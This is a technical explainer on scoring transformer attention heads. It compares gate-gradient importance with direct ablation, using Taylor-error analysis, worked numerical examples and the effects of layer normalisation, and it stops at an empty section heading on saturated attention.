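# Gradient-based importance scores for attention heads compared with direct ablation

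## What do a gate gradient and an ablation each measure?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models, and an attention head is one of the small units inside it. A model from 2018 has a hundred or so heads, and a large recent one has thousands. Researchers often want to know how much a particular head matters, either to strip out unimportant heads and save computation or to find the parts of the network responsible for some behaviour. One common method is ablation, which means removing the head, running the network again and recording how much worse the output gets. Another is to compute a gate gradient, which leaves the network whole and uses calculus to estimate how the error would respond to a slight weakening of the head. The gradient takes far less computation, so people often use it as a stand-in for ablation.

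### Heads, gates and the loss

A transformer language model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input text into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the model as a stack of layers that pass information through a running total called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers, which move information from one token to another, alternate with layers that process each token on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

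An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens it can see, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. The usual textbook description is a little different: it stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two are equivalent, since cutting the large matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum:

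$$\mathrm{MHAtt}(x) = \sum_h \mathrm{Att}_h(x)$$

Here $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the contribution of head $h$ on input $x$. Because the heads' contributions are added together, removing one head doesn't change the others in its layer. Any indirect effects occur later in the network.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used this form to attach a multiplier, or gate, to each head:

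$$\mathrm{MHAtt}(x) = \sum_h \xi_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$$

The network runs normally when $\xi_h = 1$ and without the head when $\xi_h = 0$. Michel and colleagues define the gate as taking only these two values, but the formula also works for values in between, which a derivative needs. At $\xi_h = 0.9$, the head adds the same vector scaled to nine-tenths of its length.

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. For a language model it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives about 0.69 and 0.1 gives about 2.3. Computing the loss takes a forward pass, which is one run through the layers from input to output. A backward pass then works back through the layers from the loss, applying the chain rule at each one, to compute the derivative of the loss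 with respect to every intermediate quantity. Gradient methods take little compute because one backward pass produces all these derivatives.

### Two numbers for one head

The ablation effect of a head is the loss without it minus the loss with it, all other gates staying at 1:

$$\Delta_h(x) = \mathcal{L}(x;\,\xi_h = 0) - \mathcal{L}(x;\,\xi_h = 1)$$

A positive value means the head helped on that example. Setting the gate to zero replaces the head's output with zeros, which is called zero ablation. Other replacement values are possible.

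The gradient method takes the derivative $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\xi_h$ in the intact network, at $\xi_h = 1$. Michel and colleagues average its absolute value over examples to get a head importance score:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" introduced the gate gradient as a proxy for deciding which heads to prune first. Pruning in that order removed a fifth to two-fifths of the heads in two models without noticeable harm to performance.

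To connect the two numbers, treat the loss as a straight line in $\xi_h$ with the slope that it has at 1. Moving the gate from 1 to 0 is a step of $-1$, so the predicted change in loss is $-1$ times the slope:

$$\Delta_h(x) \approx -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}$$

In the blog post *Are sixteen heads really better than one?*, which shares its title with the 2019 paper, Michel (2020) defines importance as the expected absolute change in loss between $\xi_h = 1$ and $\xi_h = 0$, and explicitly presents the derivative as a first-order approximation to it. The 2019 paper more cautiously describes the score only as the model's expected sensitivity to the gate. The difference matters somewhat, because the derivative measures sensitivity to small changes exactly but only estimates the effect of removing a head, and that estimate can be wrong.

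*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), which studies a closely related estimate, defines the error as the measured effect minus the first-order estimate. For a gate, the first-order estimate is $-\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\xi_h$, so the error is $\Delta_h + \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\xi_h$. If the derivative is $-0.02$ and removing the head raises the loss by 0.05, the estimate is 0.02 and the error is 0.03.

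### The gate derivative as an inner product

Nobody actually has to build gates into a network to get these derivatives. Write $z_h = \xi_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ for what the head adds to the stream. The head reads its input before it adds anything, so $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ does not depend on $\xi_h$, and the gate affects the loss only through $z_h$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h} = \left(\frac{\partial z_h}{\partial \xi_h}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_h} = \mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_h}$$

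and at $\xi_h = 1$, where $z_h$ and $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ coincide,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\bigg|_{\xi_h = 1} = \mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)}$$

The gate derivative is the dot product of the head's output and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. A head produces one output vector per token and the gate scales them all by the same factor, so the dot product sums over token positions as well as vector entries. To compute it, one saves the head's outputs during the forward pass and the gradients during the backward pass, multiplies them elementwise and sums the results.

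The formula also shows that a head gets a large score only if it writes a large vector in a direction to which the loss is currently sensitive. A head with a large output perpendicular to the gradient scores zero.

The score is the same whether the head's output is taken before or after its own output matrix. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, take it before and Michel and colleagues take it after, but the inner product is the same because the matrix acts linearly. However, the gate must act before the heads mix. Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in an appendix to *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, describe gates that multiply slices of the attention layer's output after the joint projection. They treat each slice as one head's contribution, but by then every slice combines output from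 all the heads in the layer. Their derivatives are therefore not head scores in the sense of the formula above, although they cite Michel and colleagues for the method.

### Attribution patching towards zero

Much of the recent evidence on how well gradients predict interventions comes from a related technique called activation patching. Researchers run a model on one prompt, replace a single component's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt, and measure the change in an output metric $\mathcal{L}$. The contrasting prompt might, for instance, contain a different name, so that a different answer is correct. If $a$ is the original activation and $a'$ the replacement, the measured effect is $\mathcal{L}(a') - \mathcal{L}(a)$, with everything downstream recomputed.

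Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a linear approximation to this procedure, which spares researchers a separate forward pass for every activation they want to test. In the notation of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, and of Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, the estimate is essentially

$$(a' - a)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}$$

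which takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass. Now let the component be a head's output, $a = \mathrm{Att}_h(x)$, and let the replacement be zero:

$$(0 - \mathrm{Att}_h(x))^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)} = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}$$

Attribution patching towards a zero activation gives minus the gate derivative, which equals the first-order estimate of $\Delta_h$. It needs no contrasting prompt, so the second forward pass is also unnecessary. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses a parameter $t$ that runs from 0 for the clean activation to 1 for the fully patched one. When the patch is towards zero, the head's output is $(1-t)\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$, so $t$ is the gate reversed, with $t = 1 - \xi_h$.

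Kramár and colleagues describe zero ablation as a special case of replacing activations with draws from a baseline distribution, but their formal definition uses pairs of prompts, so it excludes activation values that no prompt produces. They note that a definition based on distributions of activations would also be valid. The identity above depends only on the formula.

Findings on attribution patching bear on gate derivatives because, when the metric is the same, both methods use the same gradient, evaluated at the same point. They differ in the step they multiply it by. Suppose a head writes the same large vector on both prompts. Then $a' - a$ is zero, and so are the patching effect and its estimate, but ablating the head removes the whole vector and may do great damage. In other cases the step towards another prompt could be longer than the step to zero, or point in a different direction,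 so a linear estimate that is accurate for one may fail for the other. Patching studies also tend to work with smaller units than a whole head. Kramár and colleagues consider components at single token positions, and Syed and colleagues study the connections between components. An error rate from such a study can raise or lower confidence in gate derivatives, but it does not measure their error directly.

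### What each method costs

Computing gradient scores for all heads takes one forward and one backward pass per batch, however many heads there are. Measuring the effect of ablating each head takes one forward pass for the intact network and one more for each head.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open language model whose design *Olmo 3* (2025) documents, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. Ablating each head in turn takes 1,025 forward passes per batch, including one with the model intact. By the usual rule of thumb, a backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so the gradient method takes the equivalent of about three forward passes. Ablation therefore takes around 340 times as much compute. Storing the intact run and restarting each ablated run at the layer of the missing head can save about half the work, which still leaves a factor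 of about 170.

| Model | Heads | Forward passes per batch to ablate each head in turn |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, base version | 12 × 12 = 144 | 145 |
| Large translation transformer | 6 × 16 × 3 = 288 | 289 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 1,025 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 64 × 40 = 2,560 | 2,561 |
| OPT-66B | 64 × 72 = 4,608 | 4,609 |

The first two rows are the models that Michel and colleagues studied. The translation model has three types of attention in each of six layers, hence the extra factor. They ablated each head individually in these models, so the measurement was feasible, though they call it highly impractical as a routine way to score heads. The last row is the language model of Bansal and colleagues, who measured the effect of removing each of its 64 feed-forward blocks but judged the same exercise infeasible for its 4,608 heads and used the gradient score instead. They worked with 14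 tasks, each in three prompting formats, so ablating every head would have required more than 190,000 evaluations.

For whole heads, the obstacle to ablation is the compute it requires, and a team with a mid-sized model and a few hundred examples can still run it. Smaller units are too numerous to ablate one by one. Counting each head separately at each position of a 1,024-token prompt turns the 1,024 heads of the worked example into about a million components, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of that length in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind.

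### Size, sign and order

Whether the gradient is a good substitute for ablation depends on whether the score is needed for the size of a head's effect, its sign, or the ranking of heads by importance. A method can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, if every gradient estimate were exactly half the true effect, the ranking would be correct even though the sizes were wrong.

Comparing the sizes of the two scores is the most demanding comparison, and it requires both to be in the same units, which they often are not. Michel and colleagues report ablations as changes in accuracy or in BLEU, a measure of translation quality, but their gradient score uses the loss. Bansal and colleagues likewise define their measured score by a performance metric such as accuracy and their gradient score by the log-likelihood. Accuracy is poorly suited to a gradient score because it counts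 right answers, and a tiny change to a gate usually doesn't alter that count, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Still, the change of metric can account for part of a published disagreement between the two scores.

A negative gate derivative means a head is helpful, since turning it up would lower the loss, and a positive one means it is harmful. Some heads are harmful, at least on particular test sets. Of the 96 encoder self-attention heads in the translation model, Michel and colleagues found only eight whose removal changed the BLEU score significantly, and removing four of those raised it. $I_h$ discards the sign, so it cannot distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones.

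$I_h$ takes the absolute value on each example before averaging. Suppose removing a head raises the loss by 0.3 on half of the examples and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half. Its average ablation effect is zero, but if the first-order estimate were exact on every example, its $I_h$ would be 0.3. Michel and colleagues call the absolute value crucial because otherwise strongly positive and strongly negative examples would cancel. This is a defensible notion of importance, but it corresponds to the average of $|\Delta_h|$, not to the change in average loss that an ordinary ablation table reports. A fair test of the gradient has to treat the absolute value the same way in both the gradient score and the ablation score.

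Pruning requires ranking the heads by score. Before ranking them, Michel and colleagues divide the scores in each layer by that layer's $\ell_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of squares). This keeps the order within each layer, but the order across layers no longer reflects the predicted effects on the loss. For example, suppose one layer has scores of 0.4 and 0.3 and another has scores of 0.04 and 0.01. Normalisation changes them to 0.8 and 0.6 in the first layer and about 0.97 and 0.24 in the second, so the head with a raw score of 0.04 now outranks both heads in the first layer.

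JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, computed the output-times-gradient score for each head of a transformer with six layers of eight heads, trained on 40 tabular datasets. They then removed heads cumulatively and compared the results after 10, 20, 30 and 40 removals. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first gave the best result in 116 of the 160 comparisons, ahead of random removal and removing the highest-scoring heads first. The paper's stated formula is that of Michel and colleagues, but the most natural reading of its description is that the code takes the absolute value only after summing over a mini-batch, which would let positive and negative values from different examples cancel. The experiment supports the score as a rough ordering, but none of its eight cases ranks heads by measured ablation effects,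 so it leaves open how closely the gradient-based ranking matches one based on ablation.

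## Why can the slope at a working gate mispredict the effect of removing the head?

With every other gate held at 1, the loss on a single example is a curve over the head's gate value $\xi$. The first-order estimate treats that curve as a straight line. If the curve bends, the estimate can have the wrong size or sign, and it can rank heads in the wrong order.

### One end of the path

Write $\mathcal{L}(\xi)$ for the loss with the gate at $\xi$. A Taylor expansion about $\xi = 1$, evaluated one unit away at $\xi = 0$, gives

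$$\Delta = -\mathcal{L}'(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{L}''(1) - \tfrac{1}{6}\mathcal{L}'''(1) + \dots$$

The gradient method keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion. The next term contains the curvature $\mathcal{L}''$, the rate at which the slope changes as the gate moves. For a small step $s$, the terms shrink quickly because they carry factors of $s$, $s^2$, $s^3$ and so on. But removing a head moves the gate by exactly 1, and every power of 1 is 1, so the later terms are small only if the derivatives themselves are small. A smaller step would not remove the head, because a head with its gate at 0.9 is still working.

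There is also an exact form, which needs no expansion:

$$\Delta = -\int_0^1 \mathcal{L}'(\xi)\,d\xi$$

The ablation effect is minus the average slope over the whole interval, but the gate method uses the slope at one end in place of that average. This is like estimating a car's average speed over a journey from its speed on arrival. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive the same integral for models that answer questions about images. They put separate gates on the parts of a head's output that come from the image and from the text, and describe the gate derivative as the right-endpoint approximation to the integral.

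The integral also limits the error. At gate value $\xi$, the slope differs from the slope at 1 by at most $(1-\xi)$ times the largest curvature on the path. The average of $1-\xi$ over the interval is one half, so

$$\left|\Delta + \mathcal{L}'(1)\right| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{0\le\xi\le 1}\left|\mathcal{L}''(\xi)\right|$$

Cheng and colleagues prove a version of this bound and show that the estimate must have the right sign if its absolute value exceeds the bound. They also checked signs directly on 50 yes/no questions by removing the image part or the text part of selected heads, one at a time. The estimate had the right sign in 93.1% of 1,600 image cases and 90.4% of 1,600 text cases.

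The bound depends on the curvature along the whole path, which one backward pass at $\xi = 1$ doesn't provide. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) wrote out the corresponding error term for image-recognition networks but dropped it, mainly because of the computation it would take. They also expected the activation function in their networks to keep the term small.

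The error also depends on the length of the vector that the head writes. At $\xi = 1$ the curvature along the gate is $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top H\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the head's output. This is the leading error term in *When Attribution Patching Lies* for a step that takes the head's output all the way to zero. If the output doubles in length while the gradient and $H$ stay the same, the slope term doubles and the curvature term quadruples. When a head writes a short vector, the loss can be nearly linear in the gate even though the gate moves by a full unit. Heads that write long vectors, which are often the ones people care about, tend to have larger relative errors.

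### One example with a confident answer

Suppose a model chooses between two answers. Let the margin $m$ be its score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, so that the probability of the right answer is $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. As the margin rises from 0 to 6, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9975 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.0025.

The slope of this loss with respect to the margin is $-(1-p)$, the negative of the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. The same rule holds with many possible answers. *BERT on a Data Diet* (2022), a paper on choosing training examples by their gradients, notes that the gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the output scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. The loss therefore has almost no slope on examples that the model gets confidently right.

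Now let each head add some amount $c$ to the margin. With a total margin of $M$, turning one head's gate down to $\xi$ leaves a margin of $M - (1-\xi)c$, and the first-order estimate of its ablation effect is $c(1-p)$. Take $M = 6$ and a head that supplies all of it:

| Gate | Margin | Loss | Minus the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 0.011 | 0.066 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.28 |
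| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 1.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 3.00 |

The gate derivative predicts that removing the head will raise the loss by 0.015. The actual rise is 0.69, about 47 times as much, and 71% of it occurs in the last quarter of the path. Adding the curvature term of the Taylor expansion raises the estimate to only 0.059, because that term is also evaluated at $\xi = 1$, where the loss curve is still nearly flat.

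*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) calls this flattening saturation and measures it in Inception, an image classifier, by scaling an image's pixels from zero up to their real values. For most images, the output was already flat at a fifth of full brightness. It also went flat for images whose final score was well below 1, so saturation doesn't require a nearly certain answer.

The pruning paper *SInGE* (2022) makes a similar point about neurons, which can have a small gradient and still contribute strongly. It discusses multiplying the gradient by the size of the neuron's weights to correct for this. The gate derivative already includes a similar factor, because it multiplies the gradient by the head's output. In the example above that factor is 6, but the gradient is so close to zero that the product is also close to zero.

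An estimate this bad can still rank heads correctly. Suppose that three heads share the margin of 6 between them:

| Contribution to the margin | First-order estimate | Ablation effect | Effect divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0042 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.0049 | 0.0157 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.0074 | 0.0461 | 6.2 |

Every estimate is too small, and the largest effect has the worst estimate, but the estimates rank the heads correctly. On a single example, all heads share the factor $1-p$, so the estimate increases with $c$, as does the ablation effect.

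This argument relies on keeping the signs. Suppose one head subtracts 3 from the margin, another adds 1, and the total margin is 6. The estimate for the harmful head is $-0.0074$, but removing it lowers the loss by only 0.0024, because the loss was only 0.0025 and cannot fall below zero. Without the signs, the gradient ranks the harmful head above the helpful one (0.0074 against 0.0025), while ablation ranks it below (0.0024 against 0.0042).

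The logistic loss curves upwards everywhere, so if the margin is linear in the gate, the gradient estimate understates the damage from removing helpful heads and overstates the benefit from removing harmful ones. In a real network, the margin is not linear in the gate, so the estimate can err in either direction.

### Two examples and the wrong order

Heads no longer share a common factor once scores are averaged over examples, so the guarantee about order no longer holds. Take an easy example with a margin of 6 and a hard one with a margin of 0.5. Head A supplies the entire margin on the easy example and nothing on the hard one. Head B supplies 1 on the hard example and nothing on the easy one. Without head B, the hard example has a margin of $-0.5$ and the model gets it wrong.

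For head A, the easy example gives an estimate of $6 \times 0.0025 = 0.0148$ and a measured effect of 0.691. For head B, the hard example gives an estimate of $1 \times 0.378 = 0.378$ and a measured effect of 0.5. Halving each number, because the other example contributes zero, gives the averages:

| | Mean gate score | Mean ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.0074 | 0.345 |
| Head B | 0.189 | 0.250 |

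The gate score ranks head B about 25 times as high as head A, although removing head A does nearly 40% more damage.

In this model the gate score is the average over examples of $|c|(1-p)$, which weights the size of the head's contribution, $|c|$, by the probability that the intact model gives to the wrong answer, $1-p$. The weight is 0.378 on the hard example and 0.0025 on the easy one, so a unit of margin counts about 150 times as much on the hard example. During ablation, however, the weights change as the gate closes. Removing head A makes the easy example hard, and that example's weight rises to 0.5 when the gate reaches zero.

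The gradient understated the effect of removing head A by a factor of 47 and head B by a factor of 1.3. It misranked the heads because these factors differ. If it had understated both effects by the same factor, the estimates would still have been wrong, but the ranking would have been correct.

The two measures can also rank heads differently when the model is equally confident on every example. Suppose two examples each have a margin of 6. One head contributes 3 to each margin, and another contributes 5.5 to one and nothing to the other. The gate score is slightly higher for the first head (0.0074 against 0.0068), but the mean ablation effect is much larger for the second (0.236 against 0.046). The gate score adds up contributions in proportion to their size, while ablation gives more weight to concentrated contributions, because losing 5.5 from a margin of 6 once is far worse than losing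 3 twice.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* reports a case of misranking in GPT-2, on sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something. The effects were measured by activation patching with the names swapped, which replaces head outputs instead of zeroing them. Head 11 in layer 4 had the seventh-largest measured effect but ranked 27th by the gradient estimate, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

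As a warning sign for such cases, the paper also proposes dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the first-order estimate. For a gate, this ratio is $|\mathcal{L}''(1)|/(2|\mathcal{L}'(1)|)$. A value near 1 means that the first omitted term is about as large as the estimate. The ratio was 1.32 for the GPT-2 head. On the examples where heads A and B contribute, it is about 3 for head A and about 0.3 for head B. The ratio correctly marks head A's estimate as the less trustworthy one, although adding the curvature term would not have corrected it, as shown above.

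### Absolute values and averages

Some disagreements between the two scores arise because $I_h$ discards signs, while an ordinary ablation table lists the signed mean. Curvature does not cause these disagreements.

We can isolate this effect by using examples with a margin of 0 and heads with small contributions, so that the curve is almost straight. Head C adds 0.2 to the margin on half of the examples and subtracts 0.2 on the other half. Head D always adds 0.05.

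| | Mean absolute derivative ($I_h$) | Mean absolute ablation effect | Minus the mean derivative | Mean ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head C | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Head D | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

$I_h$ is four times as large for head C as for head D, but the mean ablation effect is five times as large for head D as for head C. The gradient predicts the effect of each individual removal almost perfectly, and the rankings differ because $I_h$ averages absolute values while the mean ablation effect averages signed values. $\mathbb{E}|\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\xi_h|$ can be compared with $\mathbb{E}|\Delta_h|$, and $-\mathbb{E}[\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\xi_h]$ with $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_h]$.

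A gradient score and the measured effect of removing a head can differ even when both use absolute values, if they take them at different stages. The 2016 paper by Molchanov and colleagues measures the effect of removal by two standards, the signed change in the loss on the whole dataset and the absolute value of that change. Its gradient criterion takes the absolute value on each example and then averages. The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, and the two are equal only if the head's effect never changes sign. Head C would get 0.005 by the paper's absolute standard and about 0.1 by its gradient criterion.

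In a well-trained model, averaging the gate derivatives with their signs kept can give a nearly useless score. Scaling a head's output by $\xi$ has the same effect as scaling that head's block of the output matrix by $\xi$, and training has already adjusted that matrix to minimise the average loss. At an exact minimum, no small rescaling can reduce that loss, so the mean gate derivative on the training data is zero for every head, however important. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) reports a symptom of this in image networks. Summing weight times gradient over too large a group of parameters before squaring gave a score that correlated very little with measured importance. The paper attributes this to average gradients tending to zero as training converges.

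Removing a head can change the loss even when the gate derivative is zero. If the average loss is at a minimum when $\xi = 1$, removing the head increases the loss, and the whole increase comes from curvature and higher-order terms. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) analyses an idealised case in which the gradient is zero on every example and the curvature is the same in all directions. The predicted damage from removing a head is then proportional to the average squared length of its output, although every gate derivative is zero. The paper notes that a zero average gradient with respect to the head's output would not be enough for this result, because removal subtracts a different vector on each example.

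On new data the best gate setting may not be 1, and then the signed mean can have the wrong sign. Suppose the average loss on a test set is $(\xi - 0.8)^2$ plus a constant. The derivative at 1 is 0.4, which predicts that removing the head will lower the loss by 0.4. Removal actually raises it by 0.6, because the head is only slightly too strong for this dataset and the model still needs it.

This is a decent argument for the absolute value. If the derivatives scatter normally around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, their mean absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. The 2016 paper makes this calculation and reports that the spread was more informative for pruning than the vanishing mean. There is a theoretical reason why it might be. The 2019 paper by Molchanov and colleagues identifies the mean squared gate derivative with a diagonal entry of the Fisher information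 matrix, a standard statistical measure of how sharply the model's probabilities depend on a parameter. When the loss is minus the log-probability of the correct answer and the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, a textbook identity makes this entry equal to the mean curvature. With a mean slope of zero, the second-order estimate of the mean ablation effect is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_h] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\xi_h}\right)^{2}\right]$$

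Head C satisfies these conditions. Its derivatives are all 0.1 or $-0.1$, so each squared derivative is 0.01, and half of that is 0.005, its mean ablation effect. $I_h$ can therefore carry information about average damage if the model is well calibrated and the higher-order terms are small. Even then, it is a clue to the heads' ranking rather than to the size of the damage, because the damage scales with the square of the derivative.

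Software often averages gradients over a batch before anyone can take an absolute value or a square, and the 2019 paper does this by default. With 256 examples in a batch, as in that paper's largest dataset, head C's randomly signed gradients mostly cancel. Its typical batch average is about 0.005, down from 0.1, while head D keeps its 0.025. Head C therefore scores higher than head D only if the absolute value is taken before averaging. The same cancellation occurs between the tokens of a long text if the loss for one "example" is an average over the text.

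Taking absolute values can also mix helpful and harmful components in one ranking, even when it is done after averaging. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short formal proofs and scored individual weights using gradients averaged along a path. They then zeroed the 10,000 weights with the largest absolute scores. In 16 of 18 combinations of task and model, this raised the loss more than zeroing random weights did. In the other two, the loss fell by as much as 0.031 per token. Sheng and Fu note that an absolute ranking can select connections whose effects oppose each other. They scored weights rather than heads, but $I_h$ also discards signs, so it can have the same problem.

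### Conditions for agreement

The two scores agree exactly on an example if the loss is linear in the gate from 1 to 0. If this holds for every example, their averages also agree, as long as both scores treat signs and absolute values the same way. The scores could also agree by chance if positive curvature on one part of the path cancels negative curvature on another, but this is unreliable.

Even if every later layer were linear, so that the margin changed in proportion to the gate, the logistic loss would still change nonlinearly. Measuring the change in the margin instead of the loss removes this part of the error, and head A would then get the correct value of 6 on the easy example. The logistic loss is close to a straight line only where the model is confidently wrong, so the gradient is most accurate on the examples that the model handles worst. At a margin of $-6$, for example, a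 head that contributes 1 has an estimated effect of 0.9975 and a measured effect of 0.9984.

Ranking heads correctly requires less than predicting the size of each effect. The order is correct whenever a single increasing function converts every head's gate score into its ablation effect, as happens on one example when margins are additive and signs are kept. In the simplest case, every score is off by the same constant factor. For a particular pair of heads, the order is certain if the gap between their estimates is larger than the sum of their error bounds, so it is not guaranteed when the estimates are close. Pruning a fixed number of heads requires even less, because mistakes in the order matter only if they move a head across the cut-off. But all of these conditions concern removing one head from an otherwise intact network, and removing several together adds terms for pairs of heads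 that no single-gate derivative contains.

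## Which parts of a transformer make the slope misleading?

In the worked examples above, each head added a fixed amount to the margin, and the only nonlinear step was the loss. In a real transformer, a head's output passes through several more nonlinear steps in later layers before it reaches the margin. Any of them can bend the loss curve between gate values of 1 and 0.

### The gate comes after the head's own softmax

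For each token being updated, a head scores every token it can attend to. Each score is the dot product of a query vector from the token being updated and a key vector from the token being scored. The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. When one score is well above the rest, its weight is close to 1 and a small change in the score hardly alters the weight, so saturation also occurs inside the head.

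The gate acts after the head's softmax, so that softmax adds no error to the gate derivative, however saturated the head's attention is. Researchers use gradients at the head's queries and keys to find out why it attends to a particular token. The softmax does distort those gradients, because they have to pass back through it.

The softmaxes of later heads, however, lie downstream of the gate, as do the normalisation steps, the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks (MLPs), and the final softmax that produces the next-token probabilities. A head in the first layer has all of these ahead of it, while a head in the last layer has only a few. The evidence is mixed on whether this makes the estimates worse for early heads. *When Attribution Patching Lies* estimates how fast the curvature changes along the patching path. This estimate falls by a factor of about 650 between GPT-2's first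 layer and its last, but shows no clear trend in Gemma-2-2B, a newer model from Google.

### Normalisation

Most current language models normalise a copy of the residual stream before passing it to each layer. The details vary, but the main step divides the vector by a measure of its size, so every layer receives an input of roughly standard length.

Take a head that writes a vector of length 10, at right angles to a remaining stream of length 1. With the gate at $\xi$, the total has length $\sqrt{100\xi^2+1}$. If normalisation scales this to length 1, the component in the head's direction is

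$$\frac{10\,\xi}{\sqrt{100\,\xi^2+1}}$$

This equals 0.995 at $\xi = 1$ and 0 at $\xi = 0$, so removing the head lowers the component by 0.995. The gate derivative at $\xi = 1$ is $10/101^{3/2}$, or about 0.0099, so the predicted drop is only 1/101 of the actual one.

The slope is so small because normalisation keeps only the stream's direction. The stream already points almost entirely in the head's direction, so shortening the head's vector a little barely changes where it points. Even with the gate at 0.1, the component in that direction is 0.707, so most of the fall happens as the gate goes from 0.1 to 0.

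If the head's vector is $r$ times as long as the rest of the stream, and still at right angles to it, the slope is too small by a factor of $1 + r^2$:

| Length of the head's vector relative to the rest | Actual fall in the component | Fall predicted by the slope | Actual divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0995 | 0.0985 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.358 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.354 | 2 |
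| 3 | 0.949 | 0.095 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.0099 | 101 |

The predicted fall first grows and then shrinks as the head's vector gets longer. A head whose vector is ten times as long as the rest of its stream gets a tenth of the estimate of a head whose vector is a tenth as long as the rest of its stream, although its actual effect on the component is ten times as large. The estimates can therefore misrank heads that write into different streams, for instance at different layers.

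How often this matters depends on how much of the stream a single head contributes. By the middle of a large model, the stream is the sum of hundreds of contributions, and one head is usually a small part of it, as in the first row of the table. Kramár and colleagues make the same point about nearly all the components they patch. The risk is greater for heads that write unusually long vectors, for early layers, where the stream contains fewer other contributions, and for experiments that gate a whole layer at once.

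Nanda suggests treating the denominator as a constant when computing gradients. In the example, this freezes it at $\sqrt{101}$, and the predicted fall in the head's component becomes 0.995, which is exactly right. But removing the head also scales up the rest of the stream, whose normalised component rises from 0.0995 to 1, while the frozen estimate leaves it at 0.0995. The distance between the predicted and actual normalised vectors is 1.27 for the ordinary slope and 0.90 for the frozen version, so freezing reduces the error here but leaves it large.

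Kramár and colleagues analyse the same choice in a toy model that only normalises its input. They find that freezing generally helps when the intervention turns the stream by more than 60 degrees, and often hurts when the new stream is close to the old one. They did not test freezing in a full network, and they expect it not to help for most small components.

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) also freeze the denominator, as part of a method called GIM. They want to exclude the magnification of the other components because they regard it as a form of self-repair that hides the importance of the component under study. That aim is reasonable, but it differs from estimating the ablation effect $\Delta_h$, which includes the magnification.

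### Saturated attention in later heads

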